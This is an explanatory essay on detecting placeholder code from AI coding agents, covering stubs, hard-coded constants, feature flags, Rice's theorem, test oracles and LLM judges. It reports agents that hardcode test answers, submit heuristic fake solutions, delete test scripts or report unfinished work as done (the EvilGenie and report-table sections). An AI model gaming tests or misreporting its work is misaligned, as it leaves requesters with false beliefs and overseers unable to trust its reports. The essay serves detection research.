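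A dispute about the rule shows that "surely" is too strong. In dandoy's *FP S3516 Methods should not be invariant*, a method stored a name from its parent class in the variable `id`, logged a message if the name was missing, too short or too long, and always returned `id`. dandoy argued that the result was not invariant, because the parent class could supply different names. Two other people, one of them from SonarSource, answered that the method itself never changed the value, so a single return would be enough.

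They agreed about what the code did but disagreed about what "invariant" should mean. The result varied between calls, but it did not depend on which path the method took. The log messages are more relevant to detecting placeholders. All three checks logged "returning default value" when the name was missing, too short, or too long, but no default existed. dandoy explained that an AI had generated most of the example just to illustrate the report, so nobody had asked for a default name. In a real project, a log message that describes something the next line doesn't do would be worth checking.

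JetBrains, which makes programming editors, handles the same territory with an inspection called SameReturnValue. According to JetBrains' *Method always returns the same value*, the inspection reports much less while a programmer is typing than when somebody runs it over a whole project, which JetBrains calls batch mode. In batch mode it reports any method that always returns the same constant, and any family of overriding methods that all return the same one. In the editor, a method must meet three conditions before the inspection reports it:

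- it has more than one return statement
- it does not override or implement another method
- no subclass can override it

JetBrains explains the last two. A contract may require an implementation to return a specific constant, and the programmer may still want several exits. For example, a method that handles mouse clicks may have to return `true` at every exit to signal that it has dealt with the click. And if a subclass can override a method, the override may return something else.

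The branched version of `warrantyMonths` meets all three conditions, so the programmer would see a warning immediately. The one-line version would trigger a warning only in batch mode, as would `getPriority` if every subclass also returned 6. If the subclasses returned different constants, a separate JetBrains inspection, *Method returns per-class constant*, would apply instead. It also runs only in batch mode.

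Batch mode can also find something that no check of a single method can. If the national post and the bike courier are the only carriers in the shop, every implementation of `deliversTo` returns `true`, so calling it serves no purpose. That is a good reason to look at both classes, although the alarm wouldn't show which one is wrong. Once somebody adds a carrier with a real postcode check, the implementations no longer all return the same value, and the alarm stops even though the bike courier is still unfinished.

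### Numbers without names

Programmers call an unexplained number in code a "magic number". Many tools report magic numbers and recommend replacing them with named constants. A name makes the number's purpose clear, and if the number appears in several places, changing the constant updates all of them.

The tools differ widely in what they let pass:

| Tool | Numbers ignored by default | Other allowances |
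|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle (Java) | -1, 0, 1 and 2 | Definitions of `final` variables; default values in annotations |
| ESLint (JavaScript) | None | Named constants; optionally, default values and the starting values of class fields |
| JetBrains (Java) | 0 to 10, 100, 1000 and a few decimals | Named constants; numbers in annotations and in `hashCode` methods |

Under the rules described in Checkstyle's *MagicNumber* and JetBrains' *Magic number*, the 6 in Picard's method is a violation in Checkstyle but allowed in JetBrains. The priority is the same in both cases. The lists reflect only how often small numbers are harmless.

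Some larger numbers are harmless by convention. A `hashCode` method combines an object's fields into one number so that a program can find the object quickly, and Java programmers habitually use 17, 31 and 37 in the calculation. Apache's *add 17, 31 and 37 to ignored MagicNumber* is a request to exempt these three numbers from the magic-number check in the Maven Checkstyle plugin, and the developers marked it as fixed.

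None of these rules checks whether the number is right. ESLint's *no-magic-numbers* accepts `WARRANTY_MONTHS = 24`, and it accepts a price calculation once the tax rate has a name, as in `TAX = 0.25`. If the request was to charge each customer their own country's rate, `TAX` is still a placeholder.

Programmers can also satisfy the rule with names that add no information. Error Prone's *Consider inlining this constant* warns about constants such as `ONE`, whose name only restates its value. According to an Apache commit message, developers turned some constants back into plain literals after deciding that they existed only to satisfy Checkstyle. A name is therefore weak evidence that a number is legitimate, but it does help reviewers, who are more likely to question `WARRANTY_MONTHS = 24` than a bare 24 deep inside a method.

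### Sample credentials

Secret scanners search code for passwords, access tokens and keys left there by mistake. They also have to recognise legitimate fixed values, because documentation and tests often contain made-up credentials that are harmless.

The most precise exemption is a list of exact values. GitLab's list for the secret scanner Gitleaks, reproduced in Debian's *gitleaks.toml*, contains about 20 sample tokens, with comments naming the documentation pages or tests that use them. The settings file *gitleaks config* exempts Amazon's published example key from its rule for Amazon's cloud keys. A broader exemption covers a whole location. Trivy's *Secret Scanning* describes built-in rules that allow certain paths, and advises users whose secret went undetected to check that its file is not in one of them.

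Some scanners can check a credential using information from outside the code. GitHub's *Validity checks* explains that GitHub can send a credential to the service that issued it and then show whether it is active, inactive or of unknown status. An active key is a real leak even on a documentation page, and pattern matching could not establish that as reliably.

In production code, a known sample key is a strong sign of a placeholder, so a placeholder detector should report it even if a secret scanner exempts it. Suppose an agent was asked to load a shop's payment key from a secure store but pasted in the example key from the provider's documentation instead. A secret scanner can correctly ignore this key because it isn't secret, but the shop can't take payments with it. Both tools could use the same list of sample values, and neither should report those values in documentation or tests.

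### What a repository reveals about a default

Nobody issues timeouts or return periods, so a detector can't check them with a third party. It can still look for useful evidence in the repository, which holds the project's files and their history.

The first is whether the value has a name and a single definition. Both `CARRIER_TIMEOUT` and `DOLLARS_PER_EURO` do. If the checkout also hard-coded 1.08, an operator who changed `DOLLARS_PER_EURO` would change only some of the prices.

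Next, the detector can check whether anything can override the default. Agents sometimes produce the appearance of a setting without the mechanism, as in this hypothetical version of the timeout:

```python
settings = {}

def carrier_timeout():
    return settings.get("carrier_timeout", 30)
```

If no code in the project writes to `settings`, the timeout lookup always returns 30. A search for code that writes to `settings` would reveal this. A search for code that reads the timeout should follow, because the setting has no effect if the call to the carrier doesn't use it.

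Even then, a missing override can be deliberate. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reproduces the definition of the `AnyVolumeDataSource` flag in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The flag is on by default, and another setting locks it on now that the feature has reached general availability. A comment schedules the flag for removal three versions later.

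The exchange rate passes all of these checks because, like the timeout, it has a name, one definition and a working override. The difference is that someone at the shop chooses the timeout, while the market sets the exchange rate and changes it daily. An LLM judge could often make this distinction from the names alone, but it would be wrong if the shop had agreed a fixed rate of 1.08 with its bank for the year, since the rate would then be a choice too.

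### A flag whose new branch is empty

A detector can apply similar questions to `carrier-dates`, the flag for the carrier's delivery dates. Suppose the project defines it like this:

```yaml
carrier-dates:
  default: false
  owner: delivery-team
  remove_by: 2027-01-31
```

The flag has one definition, an owner and an end date. `flag_is_on` reads the setting, so an operator can turn the flag on or off. Both branches exist and they differ, so an agent hasn't pointed both at the old code. So far, the code looks legitimate.

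The detector then has to follow the call into `date_from_carrier`, where it finds only `pass` and a TODO. If the function had a declared return type, mypy's check for empty bodies would report it too. A test gives the clearest result, with an order getting a date five days later when the flag is off and `None` when it is on.

The detector has now confirmed that turning on the flag would break the delivery date. Whether that is a defect today depends on which of the two requests the agent received. The best-known account of feature flags, *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), begins with code in the same state. Two programmers are rewriting an algorithm in a game over several weeks. Their first change moves the existing code into one function, sets a flag to `false` and adds a second function that contains only a TODO. A merge gate that rejected empty "on" branches would reject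 this change.

It would be better to raise the alarm when somebody tries to turn on the flag. If the flag's default is stored in the repository, a check could allow the empty branch while the default is `false` and reject a change to `true` until the new path passes its tests. This check would be right under both requests, but under the second it would raise the alarm only on the Monday when the shop expected to launch.

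Hodgson's testing advice fits this approach. Teams should consistently use "off" for the old behaviour and "on" for the new, then test their expected production settings twice, once with the flags they are about to release turned on and once with those flags off as a fallback. They don't need to test every combination, because most flags don't affect each other.

*Feature Flag*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends guarding only the entry points through which users reach a new feature, so an unfinished function may sit many calls away from the flag that protects it. Following those calls can be difficult, but a detector that looks only for an `if` around the empty function would raise a false alarm.

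The default in the code may also differ from the value that customers get. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report that DoorDash has more than 56,000 feature flags in about 623 repositories. A typical flag's name is defined in one file, a small function in another file looks it up, and the code that depends on it is in a third. The lookup includes a default such as `false`, but the live value comes from a separate platform. Once a feature has reached all users, its live value may be "on" while the code still contains `false`.

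If the platform has already switched on the `carrier-dates` flag for 1% of customers, the empty function is an urgent fault rather than a harmless placeholder, because those customers are getting `None` as their delivery date. A detector with access only to the repository would classify the function as unreachable.

### Owners, end dates and old flags

How long a flag should last, and whether one of its branches may be empty, depends on its purpose. Hodgson distinguishes four types, and the last column here follows from what each is for:

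| Type of flag | Purpose | Expected life | An empty branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Merge a feature before it is finished | A week or two, sometimes longer | Normal in the new branch until launch |
| Experiment | Compare versions on different groups of users | Hours or weeks | Fine if one group should get nothing extra, but otherwise ruins the comparison |
| Ops | Let operators switch off features under heavy load | Mostly short, but some emergency switches stay indefinitely | Often correct when the feature is off |
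| Permissioning | Give features to certain users, such as paying customers | Possibly years | Correct for users without the feature, wrong for those who paid |

A detector can interpret a flag's end date better if it has the flag's type. A release flag that is years old deserves attention, but an emergency switch of the same age may be working as intended. Some teams enforce the date with what Hodgson calls a "time bomb", a test that fails if the flag still exists after it expires. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes teams that prepare for removal by opening a pull request to delete the flag when they add it, while they still remember every piece of code involved.

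Code provides little of the information needed to decide whether to delete an old feature flag, as Uber's experience with its flag-removal tool, Piranha, shows. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) calls a flag stale when a feature has reached all users, or none, and the flag no longer serves a purpose. Developers may still need a flag after a complete rollout, as an emergency switch or to collect debugging information. Piranha therefore takes the flag's name, the behaviour to keep and the owner as inputs. Uber's system selects flags that nobody has modified for a set period, such as eight weeks, and sends each proposed deletion to the flag's author, who can reject it. By 2020 Uber had removed about 2,000 flags this way.

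DoorDash's newer system uses LLM agents for the deletion but takes the same precaution. It retrieves the live value from the flag platform, and an engineer confirms it before an agent edits anything. Chandratre and Datar warn that a tool working from source code alone could hardcode the wrong value. Of the 50 removals they examined, 45 produced a usable pull request, 14 of those after minor revisions. The other five left some of the old code behind, but Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50.

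Removing a feature flag can leave a fixed value in the code. Suppose a flag selected a free-delivery limit of either 40 or 50, and 50 was chosen. Once the flag is removed, the code contains only the 50. To a detector, this change would look like a silent substitution, because both replace a lookup with a constant. The rollout record would show that the constant is correct.

Age alone is a poor guide to whether developers have abandoned a flag. Tërnava traced flags in Kubernetes and in GitLab, a software development platform, and estimated that half last at least 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 days in GitLab. Kubernetes releases new versions less often, and both figures come to about six releases. An earlier study by Hoyos and colleagues, summarised in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), found that 12 Python projects removed three quarters of their flags within 49 weeks.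 By Tërnava's estimate, a detector that treated every flag over six months old as suspicious would eventually report at least half of Kubernetes's flags. It should instead compare each flag with others in the same project.

Even a very old flag may not be abandoned. Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had lasted longer than any flag their projects had removed. One of the eight, `HPAScaleToZero`, had been in the earliest stage of release since 2019, but it controls a real feature, letting Kubernetes reduce a service to zero running copies. For `carrier-dates`, the end date is more informative when considered with the empty function. If 31 January passes and `date_from_carrier` still contains only a TODO, the work has probably stopped, and the delivery team is the right team to ask why.

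## Why can the code alone not show whether it is real?

Many of the checks described so far ended with something that only a person could answer, such as whether the shop had agreed its exchange rate with the bank. It is tempting to think that a deeper analysis of the code would eventually settle these matters too. A short argument suggests otherwise:

1. Whether a function is a silent substitution depends partly on the request.
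2. The same code can meet one request and fail another.
3. A detector that reads only the code has the same input in both cases, so it reaches the same verdict in both.
4. In one of the two cases, that verdict is wrong.

A detector cannot get around this by raising its alarm only some of the time. Suppose it flags a function with probability *p*. If the function meets its request, the detector is wrong with probability *p*. If the function is a silent substitution, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1, so changing *p* lowers one only by raising the other by the same amount.

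The detector can still guess from past frequencies. If nine out of ten functions of a certain shape in a team's past changes were substitutions, flagging all of them would be right nine times out of ten. That may be good enough for some purposes, but the detector cannot tell which of the ten is not a substitution.

The weight of the argument rests on the claim that the same code can meet one request and fail another.

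### Four requests for the same two lines

Here again is the shop's function. The first two requests below it are familiar, and the other two are new.

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    return 5.00
```

**"Charge a flat 5.00 for shipping."** The function is correct.

**"Calculate shipping from the carrier's rates."** The function fails the request.

**"Add the function now so that the checkout team can start, and return 5.00 until the carrier integration lands."** Given this request, the function is an intentional stub, a placeholder that does exactly what the requester wanted. Once the integration lands and somebody writes a ticket to switch the function over, the same two lines will not satisfy the new request.

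Nobody can tell from the words "Add shipping costs" whether the code is real, because a flat price and a price from a rate table are both shipping costs.

Other documents may show more of what was requested. If the shop's help page tells customers that delivery always costs 5.00, the flat price is an established convention and the function is correct. If the ticket has the carrier's price list attached, the function is almost certainly wrong. If neither exists, the requester may have had weight-based prices in mind without writing that down, and asking them would settle the matter. But the requester may not have thought about it at all, in which case the question "Is this function a placeholder?" does not yet have a correct answer for a detector to find.

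The same code therefore gets four different verdicts, so the claim holds for `shipping_cost`. It would not hold for all code. For example, it is hard to think of a sensible request for a function that deletes the customer database whenever an order contains a particular product. But the argument only requires that some code be correct under one ordinary request and wrong under another, as fixed prices, empty handlers and default settings often are.

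### Thirty lines that still return 5.00

Someone might suspect that the trouble lies in how short the function is, and that a more substantial function would be safer to judge. Here is one:

```python
GRAMS_PER_UNIT = {"g": 1, "kg": 1000}
BAND_LIMITS = [1000, 5000, 20000]
DEFAULT_PRICE = 5.00
RATES = {}

def weight_in_grams(text):
    """Convert a weight such as '2.5 kg' to grams."""
    number, unit = text.split()
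    if unit not in GRAMS_PER_UNIT:
        raise ValueError(f"Unknown unit: {unit}")
    return float(number) * GRAMS_PER_UNIT[unit]

def weight_band(grams):
    for band, limit in enumerate(BAND_LIMITS):
        if grams <= limit:
            return band
    return len(BAND_LIMITS)

def shipping_cost(order):
    """Return the price of sending an order, by weight and country."""
    if not order.items:
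        raise ValueError("The order is empty")
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        grams = weight_in_grams(item.weight)
        total += grams * item.quantity
    band = weight_band(total)
    key = (order.country, band)
    price = RATES.get(key, DEFAULT_PRICE)
    return round(price, 2)
```

This version adds up the weights of all the items, sorts the parcel into a band and looks up a price for that band and country. But `RATES` is empty, so unless other code fills it, every lookup falls back to the default and every order the function accepts costs 5.00.

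Neither a search for suspicious words nor a rule that looks for functions whose only statement returns a constant would flag this version. A simple data-flow check would also pass it, since the weights feed into the lookup. A reviewer in a hurry would probably be more impressed by this version than by the two-line one, but both fail the request for carrier rates in the same way.

If the request was for a flat price, the short function is correct, even though it looks unfinished. The long one looks like real work but has a bug, because it rejects any item whose weight is in pounds when a flat price doesn't depend on weight.

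### The agent's report is part of the evidence

To identify a silent substitution, a reader needs to know what the agent told the requester, as well as the code and the request. The table compares two possible reports on the two-line function.

| Request | Report: "Shipping costs are done." | Report: "Every order costs 5.00 for now, because I couldn't get the carrier's rates." |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5.00 | Finished work | Finished work with a puzzling report |
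| Carrier's rates | Silent substitution | Incomplete work |
| 5.00 until the integration lands | Finished stub | Finished stub, with a reminder of what remains |
| "Add shipping costs" | Undecided, and the requester may not realise it | Undecided, but the requester can now decide |

In the second row, the code falls equally short under both reports. But a requester who knows about the shortfall can hold back the change, supply the rates or accept the flat price for a while. A detector that labels the disclosed version a silent substitution is wrong, because the agent reported the shortfall.

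The verdict does not depend on the agent's motive, because the requester is left with a false belief whether the agent forgot about the missing rates or hid them. This makes the verdict easier to reach, since an agent's motive is much harder to establish than what it reported.

The location and clarity of the disclosure matter. A TODO inside the function is useful to the next programmer, but a requester who reads only the final message will miss it. Nobody could tell from "some values may need adjusting" that the carrier's rates are missing altogether. The requester needs to know which part of the requested behaviour is absent.

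A report can also be false when the code is right. If the request was for a flat shipping price and the agent wrote "Shipping now uses live carrier rates", the function may be correct, but the shop may repeat the false claim to its customers. A report checker should flag this, but a placeholder detector should not.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Programmers often explain the limits of code analysis by citing a result from Rice (1953). In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program's output has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Röger (2026), in *Theory of Computer Science*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, gives a relevant example: no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it computes a constant function, which is close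 to what a placeholder detector would have to do.

A variation on the shop's function shows why. Let `P` be any program that needs no input:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    if finishes_within(P, steps=order.number):
        return 6.00
    return 5.00
```

`finishes_within` runs `P` for at most the given number of steps, so the function always returns a price. If `P` never finishes, every order costs 5.00. If `P` finishes after, say, a million steps, orders numbered a million and above cost 6.00.

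Now suppose that a tool could always determine whether a function returns 5.00 for every order. Somebody could put any program in place of `P`, run the tool on `shipping_cost` and learn whether that program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. So the tool cannot exist. (A real computer has limited memory and a highest possible order number, so in principle a tool could try every case, but there would be far too many of them.)

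The example also shows that the difficulty arises even for a function that always gives an answer and never runs forever. Rice proved that the general result still holds when every function is like this.

The limit remains even when the request is precise. Röger's list also includes the question of whether a program computes one particular function, such as the exact price that the carrier's table gives for each order. Even with that table, no tool can confirm every correct program and reject every incorrect one.

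The theorem limits placeholder detection less than it might seem to, because it only rules out a method that works for *all* programs. Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. The two-line `shipping_cost` obviously returns 5.00 every time. For the thirty-line version, a tool can search the project for code that writes to `RATES`. Compilers deal with similar questions when they look for code that can never run, and they leave the code alone when their analysis is inconclusive. In the same situation, a detector has to choose between reporting nothing and raising a possibly false alarm.

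The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. A tool can always determine whether a function's body is just `return` followed by a number. But the requester cares about the function's behaviour, which this check doesn't test.

Testing gives a detector an advantage here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A detector usually needs only to show their presence. If the carrier charges 48.00 to send a 20-kilogram parcel to another continent and the function returns 5.00, one test shows that the function is wrong. Proving that a complicated function handles every parcel correctly is far harder, but a typical placeholder fails on the first ordinary case.

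### The oracle problem: wrong compared with what?

That test needed the figure of 48.00, which came from the request. This need for outside information is a separate limit from Rice's theorem. A machine that could answer every question about what a program does, including those no algorithm can answer, could confirm that `shipping_cost` returns 5.00 for every order, but it couldn't tell whether 5.00 was the right price.

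Testers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function that takes a record of what a tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false, though it may return nothing for some records.

They compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer, which they call the ground truth. An oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. An unsound placeholder detector misses some substitutions, and an incomplete one flags some correct code.

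A program that crashes or writes data outside the memory set aside for it has nearly always failed, and a tester can see that without knowing the program's purpose. Barr and colleagues call this kind of general knowledge an implicit oracle. They allow for some special cases, because a crash may be the desired result in a system built to find crashes. The Java list that does not accept new elements is a milder case, since its contract calls for it to throw an exception.

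For everything else, a tester needs to know what this particular program should do. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, call this the general oracle, meaning the true expected behaviour, which is often vague and sometimes unstated. (Their own system estimates it from a change's code, title and summary.)

A placeholder function that raises `NotImplementedError` stops the program when it is called, so an implicit oracle will usually catch it. One that returns 5.00 never crashes, so only the general oracle can reveal the fault. An agent that replaces an exception with a plausible value therefore makes the placeholder much harder to find, even if it only meant to get the program running.

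Researchers have found several substitutes for a written specification, and all of them run into difficulty with new features.

A tool can compare new code with the previous version, assuming that a change should preserve the program's behaviour. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, explain that this assumption is popular because it is easy to use, but that tests which must pass on the current version can't catch faults that version introduces. If the shop used to deliver for free, the old version gives a delivery cost of zero, so the comparison would flag both a flat 5.00 and a perfect implementation of the carrier's rates.

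Some tools run a program many times and infer rules that its behaviour seems to follow. For `shipping_cost`, such a tool would infer that the result is always 5.00, and so turn the placeholder into its own specification. People can discard the incorrect rules, but they aren't very good at this. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon, one such tool, had inferred from a set of Java programs.

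When two versions of a feature are written independently, a difference between their results can point to a mistake in one of them, or it can show that the request was open. For example, if two agents receive the request "Add shipping costs" and one builds a flat price while the other builds a rate table, neither has necessarily made a mistake. It is useful to know that the request was open before anyone merges either version.

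A tester who doesn't know the right price for any single parcel may still know how two prices should compare. For most carriers, a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one, but a flat placeholder price passes that test. Requiring a much heavier parcel to cost more would expose the placeholder, but it would also flag correct code for a shop that wanted a flat price. The tester has to consult the request to choose between these two rules.

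When all of this fails, a human has to decide. People know about expectations and customs that nobody wrote down. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which human judgement can be both sound and complete, because correctness is whatever the human judges it to be. This seems roughly right for the vague request, where the flat price becomes correct or incorrect when the requester decides what they want.

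### A broken screwdriver and a working stub

Philosophers have examined the same dependence on requests by asking what it means for an artefact to malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computer system as a stack of layers. The top layer is an intention, such as a customer's wish for an app that blocks nuisance calls. The layers below it are, in order, a specification, an algorithm, the source code, the machine code and the running machine. Each layer is correct or incorrect relative to the one above it.

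According to the encyclopedia's summary of the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over a program, meaning that if the two don't match, someone should correct the program. A description of the program may contain exactly the same words, but it lacks that authority, so someone should correct the description instead.

The distinction between a specification and a description matters when agents write documentation. If the requester's ticket says "Every order costs 5.00 to ship", that sentence is a specification, and the two-line function meets it. If the ticket asked for carrier rates and the agent wrote the same sentence in a comment above its finished function, the comment accurately describes the wrong code. A detector that treats every comment as a specification would let agents excuse their own placeholders.

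Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction the way a physical tool can. A screwdriver with a bent tip malfunctions because it performs worse than other screwdrivers of the same design. But all copies of a program behave alike if the hardware works, so no copy can perform worse than the others. Their example is a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because of a slip by the programmer. On their account, the program does not malfunction, because it adds correctly. The fault is in its design, which is for adding instead of multiplying.

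A `shipping_cost` function may return a flat rate when it should have used the carrier's rates. The code is correct for a flat-rate function, so a detector that reads only the code will find no error.

De Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute this view in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguing that it treats a program as a self-contained unit through which its engineer has complete control over the machine. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault in it, and running it involves many other people and processes. A program can therefore perform badly even when neither the hardware nor the design is at fault. This seems true of an online shop, whose delivery prices might go wrong because the carrier changed its system overnight. But the dispute is about where the fault lies and who is responsible for it. Both sides start from software that doesn't do what people expected, and the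 code doesn't contain those expectations.

The specification itself can also be wrong. Someone might specify a flat price because they misunderstood what the shop's owner wanted. The agent's code would then match the specification but not the owner's intention. A placeholder detector shouldn't flag this code, because the agent delivered what the request specified. Code that meets a request can still be unacceptable to some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that privacy law, for example, limits what a program may do regardless of its specification.

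### What about a function that is plainly fake?

All this may seem too clever when you look at an example like the following:

```python
def charge_card(card: Card, amount: float) -> Receipt:
    """Charge the card and return the provider's receipt."""
    return Receipt(status="paid", amount=amount)
```

The function charges nothing. If the shop used it, customers would receive goods for free while the accounts showed that they had paid. A sensible reviewer would object without seeing the ticket, so the code alone seems enough to show that a function is fake.

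The reviewer is right to object, but has used more than the function's behaviour. Here is the same function with neutral names and no documentation:

```python
def f(a, b):
    return R("x", b)
```

The code makes a record from a fixed text and one of its inputs, as many good functions do. The reason to call the original a fake came from its name, types and documentation, which belong to the function's contract and are therefore part of the request. The reviewer didn't need the ticket because this part of the request was written in the code file.

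*When Names Disappear* (2025) tested how much language models rely on names to understand code by replacing variable and method names in programs without changing the programs' structure or behaviour. In one example, a model could summarise the program's purpose with the original names, but without them it could only describe the code line by line. Names mattered less in programming-contest problems, where a well-known algorithm may be recognisable from its structure. Business rules such as delivery prices have no such recognisable structure.

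Even `charge_card` can be legitimate. If the request was for a stand-in payment provider for the checkout tests, the function should return a successful receipt without charging the card. The reviewer was certain the code was fake because they assumed, without saying so, that it would handle real payments. That assumption is usually safe outside a test folder.

Code alone can sometimes give some evidence of whether it is real, because source files often contain pieces of the request that a tool can compare with the rest of the code. Mypy's check for empty bodies does this with the declared return type, which is a small piece of the contract. A detector could do something similar with names. A function whose name begins with "charge", "send", "save" or "delete" should normally have an effect outside itself, so a tool can follow its calls and report if it never contacts a payment provider,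 a mail server or a database.

Checking the name helps much less with functions that only return a value. A reader can see when `charge_card` doesn't charge a card, but `shipping_cost` can return 5.00 and still match its name, which doesn't show how the shop wants to set that amount. The same is true of a return period, a timeout or a default priority, so name checks can't settle most of the difficult constants from the previous section.

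Names can also mislead. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which misleading variable names harmed language models' analysis of code more than random strings did, because they led the models toward wrong interpretations. Those models were older and smaller, but in the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Names like `weight_band` and `RATES` in the thirty-line `shipping_cost` could mislead an LLM judge in the same way, by suggesting a working price table when the table is empty.

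The most serious difficulty is that the agent may have chosen the names itself. Suppose the request was "Let customers pay by card", and the agent writes a function that only creates a receipt, calls it `record_card_payment` and documents it as "Create a receipt for a card payment". Customers still can't pay by card, but a tool that compares the name, the documentation and the behaviour would find no mismatch, because all three agree.

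The project's history can help. If `charge_card` was already part of the payment interface before the agent started work, its name and documentation show what other people expected, and a mismatch with the code is strong evidence of a placeholder. If the agent introduced the name in the same change as the code, a mismatch is still worth reporting, because either the name or the code must be wrong. But a match then shows only that the agent described its own code accurately.

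## How well do detectors do when they read the request?

If the code alone isn't enough to tell an intentional stub or legitimate constant from a silent substitution, the detector can read the request as well. This kind of detector is usually an LLM judge. A program puts the request and the agent's change into one prompt, perhaps with test results or the agent's final report, and asks the model whether the change meets the request. The judge answers yes or no, normally with a reason and a quotation from the code.

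For the two-line `shipping_cost`, the prompt would contain the ticket, the function and perhaps the prices it returns for a few test parcels. If the ticket is clear, this should be easy for a capable model. Real changes are longer and their tickets less tidy. In experiments, judges' performance has ranged from almost flawless to poor, and it depends a lot on the exact question in the prompt.

### Looking for one kind of cheating

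Some of the best results come from *EvilGenie*, the comparison of judges with hidden tests. In the May 2026 version, Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each one, an agent got a folder with the problem statement, a file for its solution, some of the tests and a script to run them. The agent could edit all of these files, so it could copy the expected answers into its solution or weaken the tests. Three commercial agents from 2025 tried every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

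Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests didn't fully agree with the problem statement. On the other 145, Codex hardcoded test cases in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none. Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution more often than it hardcoded, in 20.7% of its solutions. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs correctly but return a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones, which is close to a placeholder for the difficult part of the job.

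The benchmark compared three ways of catching such behaviour. Hidden tests flagged 14 solutions that had passed all the visible tests. Seven of these cheated, three used heuristics, and the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A check for edited test files flagged Gemini CLI for deleting the test script, but it did this only after its solution had passed and was probably tidying up.

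Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges, from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, on the solutions by Codex and Claude Code. Each judge saw only the problem statement and the final solution. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate solution as a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. A detector would make the same mistake if it flagged the shop's `CARRIER_TIMEOUT`.

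These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The set had only 12 cases of cheating, too few to rank the better judges. People mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so a trick that fooled every method would count as honest work. The contest problems were also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which used more complex tasks. METR's false positive rate was 4.6%, against about 1% for GPT-5 in *EvilGenie*.

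### Asking whether the code is correct

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked their judges the broader question of whether code meets the requirement. They used more than 700 small tasks from three public collections and paired each correct program with a faulty one. The judge got the task description and one of the two programs, but no tests.

They also varied the prompt. In the shortest version, they asked the judge only for a yes or no. In another they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest they also asked it to correct any program it rejected. The table shows results for the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, a collection of short Python functions.

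| Judge | Correct code rejected, yes/no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, yes/no only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

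With the shortest prompt, even the best judges rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for more reasoning made them stricter instead of more accurate. On MBPP, another of the collections, the longest prompt raised the number of correct programs GPT-4o rejected from 184 to 451, but GPT-4o also caught nearly all of the 19 faulty programs it had previously accepted. The newest judge in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so later models may do better.

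Jin and Chen sorted the judges' reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the judge reported a flaw in the program's logic that wasn't there. In another 11.7% it misread the requirement, and in 14.1% it added a requirement that the task did not contain. This last error is a particular danger for legitimate constants. A judge could reject the flat-rate `shipping_cost` because prices "should" depend on weight or be read from a settings file, even though the ticket asks for neither.

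GPT-4o was a judge in both experiments. It wrongly flagged none of the honest solutions to *EvilGenie*'s unambiguous problems, but rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in Jin and Chen's experiment. The programs were different, but what the judge was asked to look for probably matters more. *EvilGenie* asked it to look for a specific kind of cheating, gave examples in the prompt, and counted an honest solution as legitimate even if its answers were wrong. Jin and Chen asked their judges to look for any fault, and the judges often reported one that didn't exist.

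A placeholder detector would therefore do better to check for requested behaviour that no working code implements than to judge whether the change is correct. It would miss many ordinary bugs, but tests and reviewers already check for those.

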